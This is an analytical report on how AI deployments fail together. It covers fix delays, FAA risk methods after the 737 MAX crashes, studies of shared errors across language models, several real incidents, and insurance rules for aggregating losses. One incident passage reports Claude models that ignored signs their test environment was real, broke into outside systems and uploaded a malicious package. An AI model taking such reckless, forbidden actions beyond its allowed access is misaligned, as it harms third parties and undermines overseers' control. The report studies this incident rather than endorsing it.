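The independent version scores 10 at every exponent. With an exponent of 1.2, the shared flaw makes the assistant about 30 percent worse, which might matter less than an ordinary improvement in accuracy. With an exponent of 2, it makes the assistant a hundred times worse, and the nine people who die in a normal year hardly affect the score.

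The amount worth spending each year to eliminate the risk of the faulty update varies in the same way. At $5 million per weighted death, the rate that the NRC's advisory committee tentatively suggested, it would be $5 million if deaths count equally, about $20 million at an exponent of 1.2, and $5 billion at an exponent of 2. Agreeing to count the update as one event therefore does little to determine how much to spend until people also agree on the exponent.

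With an exponent of 2, the score equals the variance of the yearly toll, about 1,009, because both depend on the square of each event's size. An analyst who ranks systems by variance is in effect using an exponent of 2, perhaps without meaning to take a position on disaster aversion.

### The delay before the fix

So far the update has gone unnoticed for a year. A patient's death depends on the flaw still being there when someone asks about the two drugs, so the toll from a flaw is roughly:

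Deaths = rate × exposure × delay

The rate is 1 death per 1,000 deployments a year, the exposure is one million deployments, and the delay is the time until the company removes the flaw. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives 1,000 deaths a year, or about 2.7 a day. If the company removes the flaw after 30 days, about 82 people die, compared with 1,000 if it takes a year.

| Delay before the fix | Deaths from the update | Standard deviation of yearly deaths | Expected weighted harm, exponent 2 |
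| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 365 days | 1,000 | 32 | 1,009 |
| 90 days | 247 | 8.4 | 70 |
| 30 days | 82 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 7 days | 19 | 3.1 | 9.4 |

Shortening the delay reduces the spread faster than it reduces the deaths, because the variance the update adds depends on the square of its toll. With a 30-day fix, the yearly toll is nearly as predictable as in the independent version.

Cutting the delay from a year to a month doesn't help the company meet the HSE criterion if accidents are counted by cause. An update that kills 82 people is still one event with more than 50 deaths, and its frequency is still 1 in 1,000 a year. To pass, the company would have to fix the flaw within about 16 days. The average toll would then be 44, with a chance of just under one in five of reaching 50, so the frequency of such events would fall to just below 1 in 5,000 a year. A regulator who relied on this limit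 alone would treat a 17-day delay as no better than a year's, but would accept a 16-day delay.

The company could find the flaw sooner if someone pooled reports of the deaths. The update kills about 19 people in its first week, whereas ordinary errors would kill about one person every six weeks. A central register would show the increase at once, but a doctor in one of the 19 towns would see only one death after a medication mix-up.

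A staged release limits exposure, but it also slows discovery if the company waits for deaths to reveal a flaw. Suppose the company notices the flaw only after the tenth death. That takes about four days if all million deployments have the update and a year if only 10,000 have it, and ten people die either way. The smaller release reduces deaths during the repair. If the repair takes another week, the expected number of further deaths is about 19 in the full release and 0.2 in the staged one. Staging therefore works best with tests or near-miss reports that can expose a flaw before anyone dies.

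A flaw shared by many copies of a model can often be fixed in all of them at once. If every deployment sends its questions to one model on the company's servers, a single correction ends the danger for all million patients. Ordinary errors have to be fixed separately, because a clearer label in one clinic does nothing for a badly worded question in another. A shared flaw is more dangerous than the same number of scattered faults while it remains hidden, but once someone finds it, fixing it costs much less per life saved. Phones that nobody updates are an exception, because they never receive the correction. A rushed correction could also introduce another shared flaw, since it goes out to many copies at once.

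### How aviation adds up the harm from one flaw

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a method for estimating the harm from one flaw across a whole fleet. Its engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, when a defect comes to light in aircraft that are already in service. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula for defects that occur at a constant rate:

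Expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

F is how often the defect occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft and T is the number of days. Their product is the expected number of times the defect will occur, much as rate, exposure and delay combine in the assistant's case. CP is the probability that one occurrence leads to an accident, FIR is the proportion of exposed people who die in such an accident, and EO is the average number of people exposed.

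The FAA applied the method after Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A faulty sensor had sent the flight computer a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and software called MCAS responded by pushing the aircraft's nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the sensor was a refurbished part with a 21-degree error that neither the repair firm nor the installation test had caught. The sensor fault was confined to one aircraft, but the whole 737 MAX fleet had the software that made it so dangerous.

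In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the Boeing 737 Max fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The House Transportation Committee puts the deaths at more than 2,900, or nearly 190 per crash. The FAA had already allowed for an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond. It assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that each crash would kill everyone on board and some bystanders. The committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years and Marco News gives it as about 45, which works out at one crash every two or three years.

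The 2011 handbook then in force advised considering corrective action on passenger fleets when the expected number of fatal events over the fleet's remaining life exceeded 0.02, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The estimate for the MAX was about 770 times that figure. But the guideline indicates when a defect may need correcting. The method has no threshold for grounding a fleet, and the head of the FAA makes that decision. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

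The estimated risk of a crash before the fix helps explain how officials could expect 15 crashes and still accept the wait. The FAA thought a fix would take about seven months, and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying, as the news outlet CJME reported. If 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 to 45 years, 15.4 crashes would be one every 9,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. Four hundred aircraft fly only about 230 aircraft-years in seven months, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be roughly 1 in 50. This crude estimate is probably too low, because the fleet would have needed years to grow to 4,800. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air accident, killing everyone on board.

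One crash isn't enough to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the outcome unlucky, but there were reasons to doubt one of the estimate's inputs. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The House Transportation Committee called this a gross overestimate, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. A single test is weak evidence about the average crew, but the formula multiplies its factors, so if one crew in ten failed to respond in time, rather than one in a hundred, the forecast would rise tenfold to 154 crashes. An optimistic assumption about a shared design understates the risk of every aircraft that uses it.

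The National Academies found that the 2011 handbook compared only a single best estimate of risk with its guidelines, with no range of uncertainty. The Transportation Department's inspector general also asked the FAA to update the handbook's safety data and review its guidelines, and the FAA agreed, according to the news site HSToday. The draft revision recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, such as human reliability.

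### What the FAA counts as its unit

TARAM's unit is one condition across the affected fleet. The handbook defines an event as something that happens to a particular aircraft, much as this report defines an occurrence, and then adds up all the accidents expected from the same condition. Those accidents can be years and continents apart, and each can need its own trigger, such as another faulty sensor. Boeing used a similar unit in its internal safety rule, which appears in documents published by the House Transportation Committee (2020). Boeing treated a condition as a safety issue if the probability of a catastrophe was above 1 in 10 million. If the probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, the condition was a safety issue unless the chance of a catastrophe during the fleet's remaining life was below 10 percent.

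People at the FAA saw the Lion Air crash differently depending on whether they treated it as a single accident or as one of many that the same cause could produce. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency's head of aviation safety described the crash to members of Congress in February 2019 as a "one-off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. Two months earlier, the FAA's own engineers had treated it as evidence of a condition that could cause 15 more crashes. The official later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the engineers' analysis.

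Grouping accidents by cause doesn't commit the FAA to disaster aversion. Its formula adds up expected deaths linearly, so 15 crashes with 190 deaths each count the same as 2,850 separate deaths. The draft revision makes one distinction between accidents. While a fix is under way, it normally allows up to three expected deaths on larger aircraft, but only one if the fix is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight.

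For the medication assistant, the limit of three expected deaths would give the company about 26 hours to remove the faulty update. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people exposed, the draft instead sets a limit of 0.02 "weighted events", where an accident that kills everyone exposed counts as one event, however many people die. Each deployment exposes one patient, so under this limit each death would count as a full event and the company would have about ten minutes. The FAA wrote these limits for aircraft, and the second result shows how poorly such a measure can work when each deployment exposes only one person.

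Analysts also have to define the condition. The Lion Air analysis concerned how MCAS responded to a faulty sensor reading. An engineer who chose a narrower condition, such as one repair firm's calibration errors, would have predicted far fewer crashes. The draft handbook lets analysts choose another point in the causal chain if that simplifies or improves the analysis, provided they record how it relates to the original safety issue. For the assistant, the condition could be "the missing warning about two drugs" or "errors in the training data", each with a different death toll.

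TARAM starts only after someone has identified a condition, so it can estimate the 1,000 deaths a year that the faulty update would cause but not the 1 in 1,000 chance that the company ships such an update. The HSE criterion requires both numbers. For AI, estimating the second would require evidence on how often separate deployments fail together.

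## Do AI deployments fail together in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give the same questions to several AI models, or to several copies of one model, and check whether they make the same mistakes. The correlations in these experiments often exceed 0.5. They aren't directly comparable to the 0.0001 in the medication example, because the models all get the same questions, whereas the 0.0001 describes two patients in different towns, who will rarely ask about the same pair of drugs.

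An experimental correlation therefore applies directly to deployments that back each other up, such as the clinic and the pharmacy that check the same prescription. If one deployment gives a patient dangerous advice, the correlation also suggests how likely another deployment is to do the same when an unrelated patient asks the same question.

### Copies of one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 openly available language models 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten. Across the questions, the errors correlated at 0.906 when the same model answered twice and at 0.591 when two different models answered.

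With errors this similar, averaging hardly helps. Averaging N copies' answers is equivalent to averaging N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For 30 copies with a correlation of 0.906, that is 1.1 independent answers. Teams of 30 reduced error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been at least 74 percent if the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but did not change their shared error.

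The copies had not influenced each other's first answers. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation in the remaining errors. Each model has a typical error on each question, and its copies' errors vary independently around it. The models were small by current standards, and on 30 to 63 percent of the questions they were wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the figure of 0.906 may not hold for better models or easier tasks.

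More accurate models can still have this problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer a teammate's hidden habits or goals in cooperative tasks such as the card game Hanabi. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
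| All three would be wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| The other two are wrong when one copy is | 50% | 82% |

The better model made about a third as many mistakes, but when one copy made a mistake, the other two usually made it too. Asking a second copy would rarely have exposed the error. Beaumaster and Schrater treat the results for the GPT model as exploratory, and a game is limited evidence of how models behave in deployment.

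They also show that shared errors can be an advantage. Suppose two judgements are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If the system fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 percent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 percent when they are all shared. If the system fails when either is wrong, sharing all errors lowers the failure rate from 36 to 20 percent, because the errors fall on the same occasions. Using the same model twice is therefore a poor backup, but it can suit a process in which every step must go right.

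*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI-written programs fail the same tests. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell on tests at random. The overlap was significantly greater than chance would explain for 66 percent of pairs on ordinary tests and 72 percent on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

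They then let groups of five programs vote. The groups achieved 44 percent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, but only 24 percent when one model had written all five programs. Changing the prompt style barely affected which tests a program failed. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same limit mathematically, showing that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove an error that all copies of a base model share. The code results may partly reflect tests that any programmer would fail, although Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing the extreme inputs separately.

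### Different models from one maker

A customer worried about shared flaws could buy a second, different model from the same company. To find out how much the maker matters, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The collection from the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two good models as similar just because both are usually right.

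Models from the same maker agreed more often than other models, by 6.6 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points in the Helm data, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and some other features. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the effect of a shared maker was too small to distinguish from chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise could not show that models from the same family had more similar errors than other models.

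These averages include some very closely related models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was apparently an extension of a text-only relative, chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The maker's name is therefore an unreliable guide to what two models share. Companies also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which is called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that the resulting models can inherit the original model's weaknesses.

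Whether models fail together may depend more on how capable they are than on who made them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 invented market situations and recorded what they would trade. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was significantly higher for pairs that scored well on general tests of ability. Sharing a provider had no significant effect on it.

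Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so treating the pairs as separate observations probably overstates the certainty of the link with capability. A moderate effect of the provider could also go unnoticed in so small a sample. In Kim and colleagues' much larger Hugging Face data, sharing a maker had a clearer effect than a modest difference in accuracy, but the reverse was true in the Helm data.

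### Models from different makers

Switching to another company's model removes only part of the overlap in errors. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time in the Helm data and about 40 percent in the Hugging Face data. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, the figures would be 33 and 13 percent.

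This measure doesn't show how often two models fail together, because it only covers questions that both got wrong. Two models that each fail on 10 percent of questions might both fail on 1 percent or on 10 percent, and in either case could give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both fail. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so two models that have nothing in common might both give one.

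Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A simpler version counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. If they agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

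Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. However, the measure assumes that models with nothing in common would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. More accurate models may make similar mistakes because they rule out the implausible options and choose the one that is nearly right. The work covers only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the trend holds for long written advice.

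Models' mistakes can also become more similar without causing more joint failures, because better models make fewer mistakes. In Beaumaster and Schrater's experiment, the chance that all three copies were wrong still fell from 16 to 9 percent. A backup helps less as models improve, but the whole system can become safer.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair of models' answers together, as in a zip file. Texts compress better together when they share patterns. They also checked which of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how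 likely each pair was to agree by chance on each question.

Pairs whose patterns differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference and shared errors averaged −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after Tieman and Markou controlled for capability and similarity of meaning. Excess agreement on wrong answers, where zero is chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. A buyer could use such a test to choose a better backup, but the association is weak, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

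The figure is higher for forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to put probabilities on 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models, all now old, had errors that correlated at 0.77 on average. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. On this measure, two forecasters who always say 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors, even when nobody could have made a better forecast.

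Models from different makers probably fail together partly because they train on much of the same public text. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse how several models can fail on the same rare case because it is missing from their shared data. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a company trains its model on a million documents chosen at random. The chance that the fact is missing is about 37 percent. If three companies choose their documents separately, the chance that all three miss it is about 5 percent, but if they use the same documents, it stays at 37 percent. They would need about 4.6 times as many shared documents to reduce it to 1 percent.

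The task itself can also cause failures to overlap, as it did when Knight and Leveson's students independently made the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five coding tools running 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test the students' programs had faced. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random cases.

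More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, where fewer than three would be expected if failures were independent.

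Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several makers.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. About 68 percent of the groups never failed. The worst groups failed 419 times, so diversity protected against one bad program much better than against a mistake that a majority shared. The experiment used only one specification, which dates from the 1980s, and the models may have seen discussions of it in training.

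### The case for a single algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. Critics, including Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, argue that it can shut the same people out of every opportunity. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the firms' rankings were independent.

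Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that most objections to a single algorithm fail. To the objection that it can shut the same applicants out of every firm, they reply that an interview does little for someone who doesn't get the job, and that the number of jobs is the same however many algorithms the firms use. If all firms share a ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. Different algorithms would give the jobs to different people, but just as many applicants would go without one.

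Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several algorithms together contain more information than one. But a firm could combine the algorithms into a single system that does at least as well, although they are unsure whether this is practical. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision depends on one ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan mainly discuss hiring, and the argument about jobs does not carry over to accidents. Someone else gets the job when a faulty algorithm rejects a good applicant, but no other patient is saved when a faulty assistant kills one. Accidents are closer to a case they set aside, in which every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed mark. An applicant then has a better chance of being hired with several different algorithms than with one, just as a patient who asks two different assistants has a better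 chance of hearing the warning.

Variety has a smaller benefit for patients who consult only one assistant. If each model is equally likely to have a fatal flaw, dividing the patients among ten models leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, but each flaw causes about a tenth as many. The argument about finding and correcting faults does apply to accidents, because one correction can reach every copy of a shared model. A varied market could even have more deaths if flaws remained in place for longer.

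### Why identical copies do not all fail at once

All million copies of the medication assistant lost the same warning, but only about one in a thousand was involved in a death during the year. A copy causes harm only if someone asks about the two drugs, follows the advice and has no other protection. For example, one clinic may have a pharmacist who checks every prescription, and another may have instructed the assistant to consult a separate database of drug interactions.

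Using different prompts can help, but the evidence on how much is mixed. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, a revised prompt lowered the average error by 0.2 orders of magnitude in the models that ran both versions. In the code experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, programs still failed largely the same tests when the prompts differed. A hospital that writes its own instructions may therefore have a safer assistant than its neighbour's, but one that still fails in the same situations.

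Randomness can also make copies behave differently, since many models choose their words partly by chance and can give different answers to the same question. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors from this randomness, which another attempt may avoid, from errors from the training data, which another attempt will usually repeat. Copies that each omit the warning half the time would harm some of the patients who ask about the two drugs and spare others, even though all the copies have the same defect.

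Safeguards outside the model can be more effective because they don't have to share its weaknesses. A simple program that blocks the two drugs from appearing on one prescription works whatever the assistant says. But if every clinic buys that program from the same supplier, a fault in it is a second flaw that they all share.

### Three real cases

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists several things AI systems can share, including training data, an ancestor model, a training procedure, and the tools and prompts around the model. The same list can help identify the shared element after harm has occurred.

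Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users had it turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. At the peak in early January 2026, it posted them at a rate of about 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 a day, according to a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh that Bloomberg reported. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced further blocks a few days later.

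The images shared one model, one editing tool and one set of weak safeguards. But each image also needed a user to request it, so the shared flaw made thousands of deliberate acts possible without causing any of them alone. The scale depended on how easy the tool was to use and how many people had access to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the misuse of AI for intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

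The second case is ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adding up the weekly figures over a year could count the same person many times.

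These numbers describe users' condition, but don't show that ChatGPT caused it. Many people may have been ill before they used it, and some may have received useful help. The users did, however, share a model that tended to respond in certain ways. OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. One update could therefore change the quality of responses for a very large number of people at once. To estimate how much harm the earlier version did, researchers would need to know how often it gave bad responses in ordinary use and what happened to the users afterwards.

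The third case is much smaller. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic counted the four intrusions separately in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

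The mistaken connection is one possible shared cause. Another is the models' behavior, since Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model with no route to the internet could not have reached an outside system, and a more cautious model might have stopped when it saw signs that the system was real. Closing the connection would prevent another intrusion by that route, but the same recklessness could still do harm wherever else these models have access to real systems.

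## How do insurers and courts count losses from one cause?

Insurance contracts contain some of the most detailed aggregation rules in use, and courts have been interpreting them for decades. Most liability policies have a deductible, which is the part of a loss that the customer bears, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. If both apply to each event, the number of events can decide who bears the loss. (Confusingly, many policies call the unit they count an "occurrence", even if it contains thousands of separate losses.)

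### Who gains when claims are joined

Suppose the company that makes the medication assistant has a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $20 million limit, both per event. The faulty update kills 1,000 people and each family has a valid claim for $50,000, so the claims total $50 million. As before, the deaths are spread evenly across 50 regions and ten pharmacy chains.

| What the policy treats as one event | Number of events | Claims in each | Insurer pays | Company pays |
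| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each death | 1,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $50 million |
| All deaths in one region | 50 | $1 million | $0 | $50 million |
| All deaths at one pharmacy chain | 10 | $5 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| All deaths from the update | 1 | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |

If each death counts as an event, no claim reaches the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the update counts as one event, the company bears only one deductible but can collect only up to one limit. The company does best in this table with ten events, because each loss exceeds the deductible but stays under the limit.

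Larger claims reverse the incentives. If each family had a claim for $3 million, the insurer would owe $2 million on every claim, or $2 billion in total, if the deaths were separate events. It would still owe only $20 million if they were one event. (Many policies also cap the total for a year, which would reduce the larger figure.)

Insurers argue for joining claims in some cases and against it in others. In a UK Supreme Court case published by The National Archives, the insurers of a solicitors' firm wanted to join many investors' claims, which would have capped the payout at £3 million. Two insurers of the same customer can also disagree. Mondaq's *Counting Claims After Lloyds TSB* points out that the insurer that pays first may want claims joined so that together they reach its limit, while the insurer that covers losses above that limit wants them kept apart.

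Courts often read an unclear insurance term against the insurer that wrote it. But according to Devereux Chambers' *Watch your Words*, English courts generally read aggregation clauses neutrally because the same clause can help either the insurer or the policyholder.

### Events and the four unities

The usual English test for an event comes from an arbitration over hijacked aircraft. In September 1970, Palestinian militants hijacked four airliners and blew up three at Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan, and the other at Cairo. The aircraft's insurers had bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and the dispute was over how many events the losses came from. Kerr (1972), in *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances*, decided that the three losses at Dawson's Field arose from one event and the Cairo loss from another.

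Under Kerr's test, losses are judged by how an observer would see them and by how much unity they have in cause, place, time and the purposes of the people responsible (Clyde & Co, 2013). Lawyers call these four factors the unities. The Court of Appeal approved the test in 2003 but called it only a template, to be used with intuition and common sense (Devereux Chambers).

A shared plan may not be enough to make separate losses count as one occurrence. In May 1998, rioters destroyed 67 supermarkets across Indonesia over two days. There was evidence that someone had coordinated the riots centrally, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not make the losses one occurrence, because different people had caused them in many places.

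The deaths from the faulty update have unity of cause, but they happen in a thousand towns over a year, and nobody intended any of them. The company could argue that the event is the release of the update, which happened once. It would then have to show that the release was not too remote from the deaths. Fenchurch Law lists three requirements for losses to arise from one event: a common factor that can properly be described as an event, a causal link, and a link that is not too remote.

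Two rulings show how uncertain that last requirement is. In a dispute over restaurants and bars that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, the court accepted that the first human infection in Wuhan was a single occurrence but found it too remote from the business's losses to group them together, according to Stewarts' *Covid-19 business interruption insurance examined again by the Court of Appeal*. Fenchurch Law describes a case in which a court agreed with arbitrators that later claims for respiratory illness all arose from the attack on the World Trade Center. A court can therefore attribute illnesses that begin at different times to one event if it considers the link strong enough.

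### Events and originating causes

Some policies combine all losses from one "event", and others combine all losses from one "originating cause". English courts read "originating cause" much more broadly. In a 1996 case quoted in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation* (Menzies, 2024), Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". A cause can be a continuing state of affairs, or even something that failed to happen.

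In one case that Devereux Chambers describes, an underwriter's negligence in writing 32 insurance contracts did not count as an event, because an event is something more definite that happens. In another, thieves and vandals damaged goods at the Port of Sunderland over time. The policy combined losses that had one original cause, and the court accepted the port's inadequate security as that cause, even though the thefts were separate acts.

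Even the wider wording requires more than similar mistakes. In a 1995 case about several underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the policy referred to an originating cause, but the judge refused to combine the losses because each underwriter had made his own decisions. Devereux Chambers suggests that there could have been one originating cause if the underwriters had reached a shared misunderstanding in a joint discussion.

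By that reasoning, the deaths from the faulty update would probably have one originating cause, since every copy lost the warning through the same mistake in the training data. Two models from different companies that omit the same warning are a harder case. If the errors arose separately, they resemble the underwriters' separate decisions. But if both models learned the error from the same faulty web page, a lawyer could argue that the page was the originating cause of all the deaths.

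### American tests and batch clauses

Most American courts use the cause test, which counts the causes of the damage. Under this test, a driver who loses control once and hits three cars in immediate succession has had one accident. A few courts have used the effect test, which counts injuries or damaged things, so the same driver has had three accidents. For the faulty update, the effect test gives 1,000 events, while the cause test could give one if a court treats the release as the cause.

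New York courts use a third approach, the unfortunate event test. OpenJurist's *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, a 2003 federal appeal judgment, describes the 1959 case behind the test. Two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart in one heavy rainfall. The court counted two accidents because the contractors were liable for their negligence in building each wall, not for the rain. Later courts have looked to the event that makes the insured party liable, "not some point further back in the causal chain".

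New York's test can count losses as separate accidents even when they happen very close together. In a 2015 case, a dump box attached to a truck hit a highway overpass and broke away, and related accidents soon followed. The court counted three accidents, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015).

The 2003 judgment justifies counting each claimant separately in liability cases as a way to ensure compensation for injured people who had no part in negotiating the insurance policy. That works when claims are large. But if the $50,000 claims against the assistant's maker are counted separately, the insurer pays nothing and the families depend on the company's own money.

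Product liability policies often avoid the argument with a batch clause, which treats all claims from one defect or one production lot as a single event. Some of these clauses also assign the whole batch to the year of the first claim, so claims made over several years share one deductible and one limit. Of the rules described here, a batch clause comes closest to counting claims by their cause.

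A batch clause still has to define the defect. Suppose the mistake in the training data removed the warnings for three pairs of drugs, and the $50 million in claims is split equally among them. If each missing warning is a defect, there are three events and the insurer pays $47 million. If the mistake in the data is the defect, there is one event and the insurer pays $20 million.

### Lloyds TSB and 22,000 pension customers

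British advisers eager to earn commission on personal pensions persuaded many people to leave workplace schemes that would have served them better. Lloyds TSB paid about £125 million in compensation on some 22,000 claims, an average of roughly £5,700 each. The largest claim was £35,000, and the bank's insurance policy had a deductible of £1 million per claim, so the insurers owed nothing unless claims could be combined.

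The policy joined claims that resulted from any "single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The bank proposed its managers' failure to train and monitor the advisers as the unifying factor. CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* sets out how three courts responded:

- The Commercial Court accepted the failure to train the advisers as a single omission that had caused all the claims.
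- The Court of Appeal held that poor training was not the direct cause, and could not by itself have made the bank liable to a customer. It nevertheless joined the claims as a related series, because the advisers' breaches were very similar and had a common origin.
- In 2003, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the insurers by five votes to none. The act that made the bank liable was an adviser's failure to give a particular customer the best advice, and that was a different failure for each customer.

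Lord Hoffmann said the main clause was so narrow that the words in brackets should not be used to bring in a common origin. The courts did not doubt that the claims might share a cause, and Lord Nicholls found the lower courts' conclusion very attractive, but the judges based their decision on the wording of this policy.

In a similar dispute, Countrywide Assured Group v Marshall, the policy treated losses as one if they were attributable to "one source or original cause". The judge held, on assumed facts, that a lack of proper training could be that source or cause. The insurers' limit was £1 million for any one claim, so treating the claims as one could cap their payment. The same kind of management failure could be legally irrelevant under a policy with different wording.

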